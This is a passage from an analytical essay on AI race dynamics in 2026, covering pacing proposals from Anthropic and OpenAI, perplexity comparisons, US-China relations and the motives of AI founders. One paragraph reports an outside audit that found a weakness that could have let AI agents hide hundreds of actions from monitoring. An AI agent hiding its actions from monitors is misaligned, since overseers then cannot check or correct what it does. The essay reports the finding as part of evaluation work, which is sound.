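There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. These statements make it likely that Anthropic postponed something, but not that it would otherwise have started in November.

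OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had stopped in response to OpenAI's pause could have held back for three weeks while OpenAI was training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag like this can be enough to prevent firms from holding back when they otherwise would.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. But Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. METR and Redwood Research did find serious weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluators can therefore find problems that a company has missed,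 but they cannot yet assure its rivals that it has stopped development.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the same problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published a few hours after Amodei's November essay. They wrote that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes the next threshold.

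They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives each successive piece of a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive.

The figures are hard to compare because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, 2⁻²⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 pieces, its perplexity is 2^(200/100), or 4. If the other divides it into 125 pieces, its perplexity is 2^(200/125), or about 3. The second model gets a lower, better score even though it predicted the passage no better. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone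 limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A public measure could also become a league table, which might worsen competition for rank.

### New models and missing rules

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

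These releases do not strictly break any promise. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and a company can release a model that it trained before deciding to slow down. But each release pressures competitors to respond. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought research would probably continue at the same speed while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. That could reduce misuse, but it would not slow the automation of AI research inside the companies.

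In early December 2026, no federal law limited how fast American companies could develop AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation that would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check their proposed limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Their plan could therefore work in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would call for penalties, as in Amodei's proposal.

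Some critics think such rules would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. Both could be right, since a rule can reduce a real risk and also hurt a competitor.

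Sacks's criticism is much stronger against expensive paperwork than against a waiting period that applies only to frontier models. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the bill would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The waiting period has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while smaller companies catch up.

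Amodei also opposes using federal law to override stricter state laws or shield companies from liability, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect Anthropic. But in October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including how it treats state laws. The essay came after the leak, so it does not show what Anthropic would have accepted in private.

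### Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about advanced AI. Both measures resemble what Schelling recommended for nuclear rivals. They make it less likely that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. They also require neither side to give up an advantage, so they provide little evidence about whether either government would accept a limit. The Shenzhen declaration of November promised talks on nuclear risks but did not settle how fast any country may develop AI.

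Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", which sounds like a zero-sum belief. Trump's worry about a "deep second position" is harder to interpret, because a distant second place can be dangerous as well as humiliating. Alberto also says Altman hinted that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a slowdown, which would be an attempt to offer status as a reward for restraint.

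Beijing objected too. According to Alberto's newsletter, Xi saw Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI and keep American dominance. The newsletter is a second-hand source, but the objection has some basis in Amodei's essays. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls against it, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

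Even an equal slowdown would give the leader a longer head start. Suppose Chinese developers need six months to reach the present American level. If both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs twelve months to cover it. The United States would then be the only country with each new capability for twice as long. As with the Baruch Plan, the country that is behind could refuse such terms out of pride or fear.

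### Fear, profit or the wish to be first?

Private documents are better evidence of motive than speeches, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, made some public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

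Both emails express fear that a rival will win, which Hobbes called diffidence. But Altman was writing to a potential backer who already distrusted Google, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade that reader.

Other documents from the lawsuit point to different motives. In 2017, when the founders were arguing about a commercial version of OpenAI, Brockman asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk in an email that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over the technology, and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The email is about power and perhaps status, but it records only Sutskever's suspicions about what Musk and Altman wanted. Lawyers also chose which documents to use, so the collection cannot show which motive was most common.

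Engineers now say that China will build the technology if they don't, but people did not give this reason when OpenAI began, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The emails support their account, since the rival that worried Altman and Musk was Google. Fear of China cannot explain why the race started, though it may still be sincere today, because Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier than they were in 2015.

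Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that incentives explain most of the behaviour, and put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has got used to extreme risks. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In the worked example's terms, people who accept such odds act as if *C*, the further loss from ruin, were small.

Fear of careless rivals has also led people to start competing AI companies. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared Google. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking their concerns seriously. Musk later started xAI, saying that AI was coming whether he took part or not and that he would "rather be a participant".

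A developer can race for this reason without caring about rank. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival builds it. If the company has an even chance of winning at full speed, racing gives AI a 70 per cent chance of going well overall. If winning carefully would raise the company's 80 per cent to 90, slowing down alone is better than racing only if the company still has more than a one in three chance of winning.

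This would explain why a company might accept a delay of six weeks, refuse to stop alone and ask for a law that slows everyone down. The weakness is in the first two numbers, because each company can believe it is the safest, but at most one is right. Vanity may contribute to that belief, though people can overestimate their own judgment without being vain.

Rivals are only one of the reasons Amodei gives for rejecting a full pause. He also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If he would not, no treaty with China would change his mind, and the obstacle would be his optimism about AI rather than rivalry.

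The wish to be first probably plays some part, but the record does not let us separate it from the desire for money, power or safety. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) notes that some people see Amodei as a "control-oriented" figure who wants to shut out competition, but this is an opinion about his motives, not evidence of them. Moving faster is not always more profitable, either. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the news, but they evidently did not punish the company for it.

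Concern for reputation may sometimes also encourage caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. He is describing his own success, and Zvi suspects that some applicants tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. If the account is broadly right, though, competition for talent can spread safety practices without a law.

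### What to watch in 2027

The first test comes in January. If Anthropic has not met its own standard by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, delaying pretraining further would be strong evidence that a company can hold back under pressure. Starting pretraining anyway would support the weaker claim that rivalry makes restraint harder, but it would not show that the company wanted status, because revenue and fear of the rival could explain the decision on their own.

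A limit that outsiders can verify would better test the stronger claim. Developers who fear their rivals should become more willing to accept a limit as inspection improves. If companies or governments refused one even though they could check that everyone else was complying and could expect to share the benefits, the wish to be first would be a much more plausible explanation. Offering China relaxed export controls in return for a verified limit would help show whether it objects to slowing down or to staying behind.

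Governments could also use the new incident channel to report their own failures. A candid report of a serious incident would count against the claim, because it would damage the reporting government's prestige and help a rival avoid the same accident. If governments reported only trivial incidents, or used the channel only to complain about each other, that would count slightly in the claim's favour.

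How a developer acts when a careful rival is about to win may reveal the most about its motives. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. A developer that fears only a reckless winner has good reason to keep such a promise, but one that wants to be first will be tempted to find fault with the rival's safety or values.
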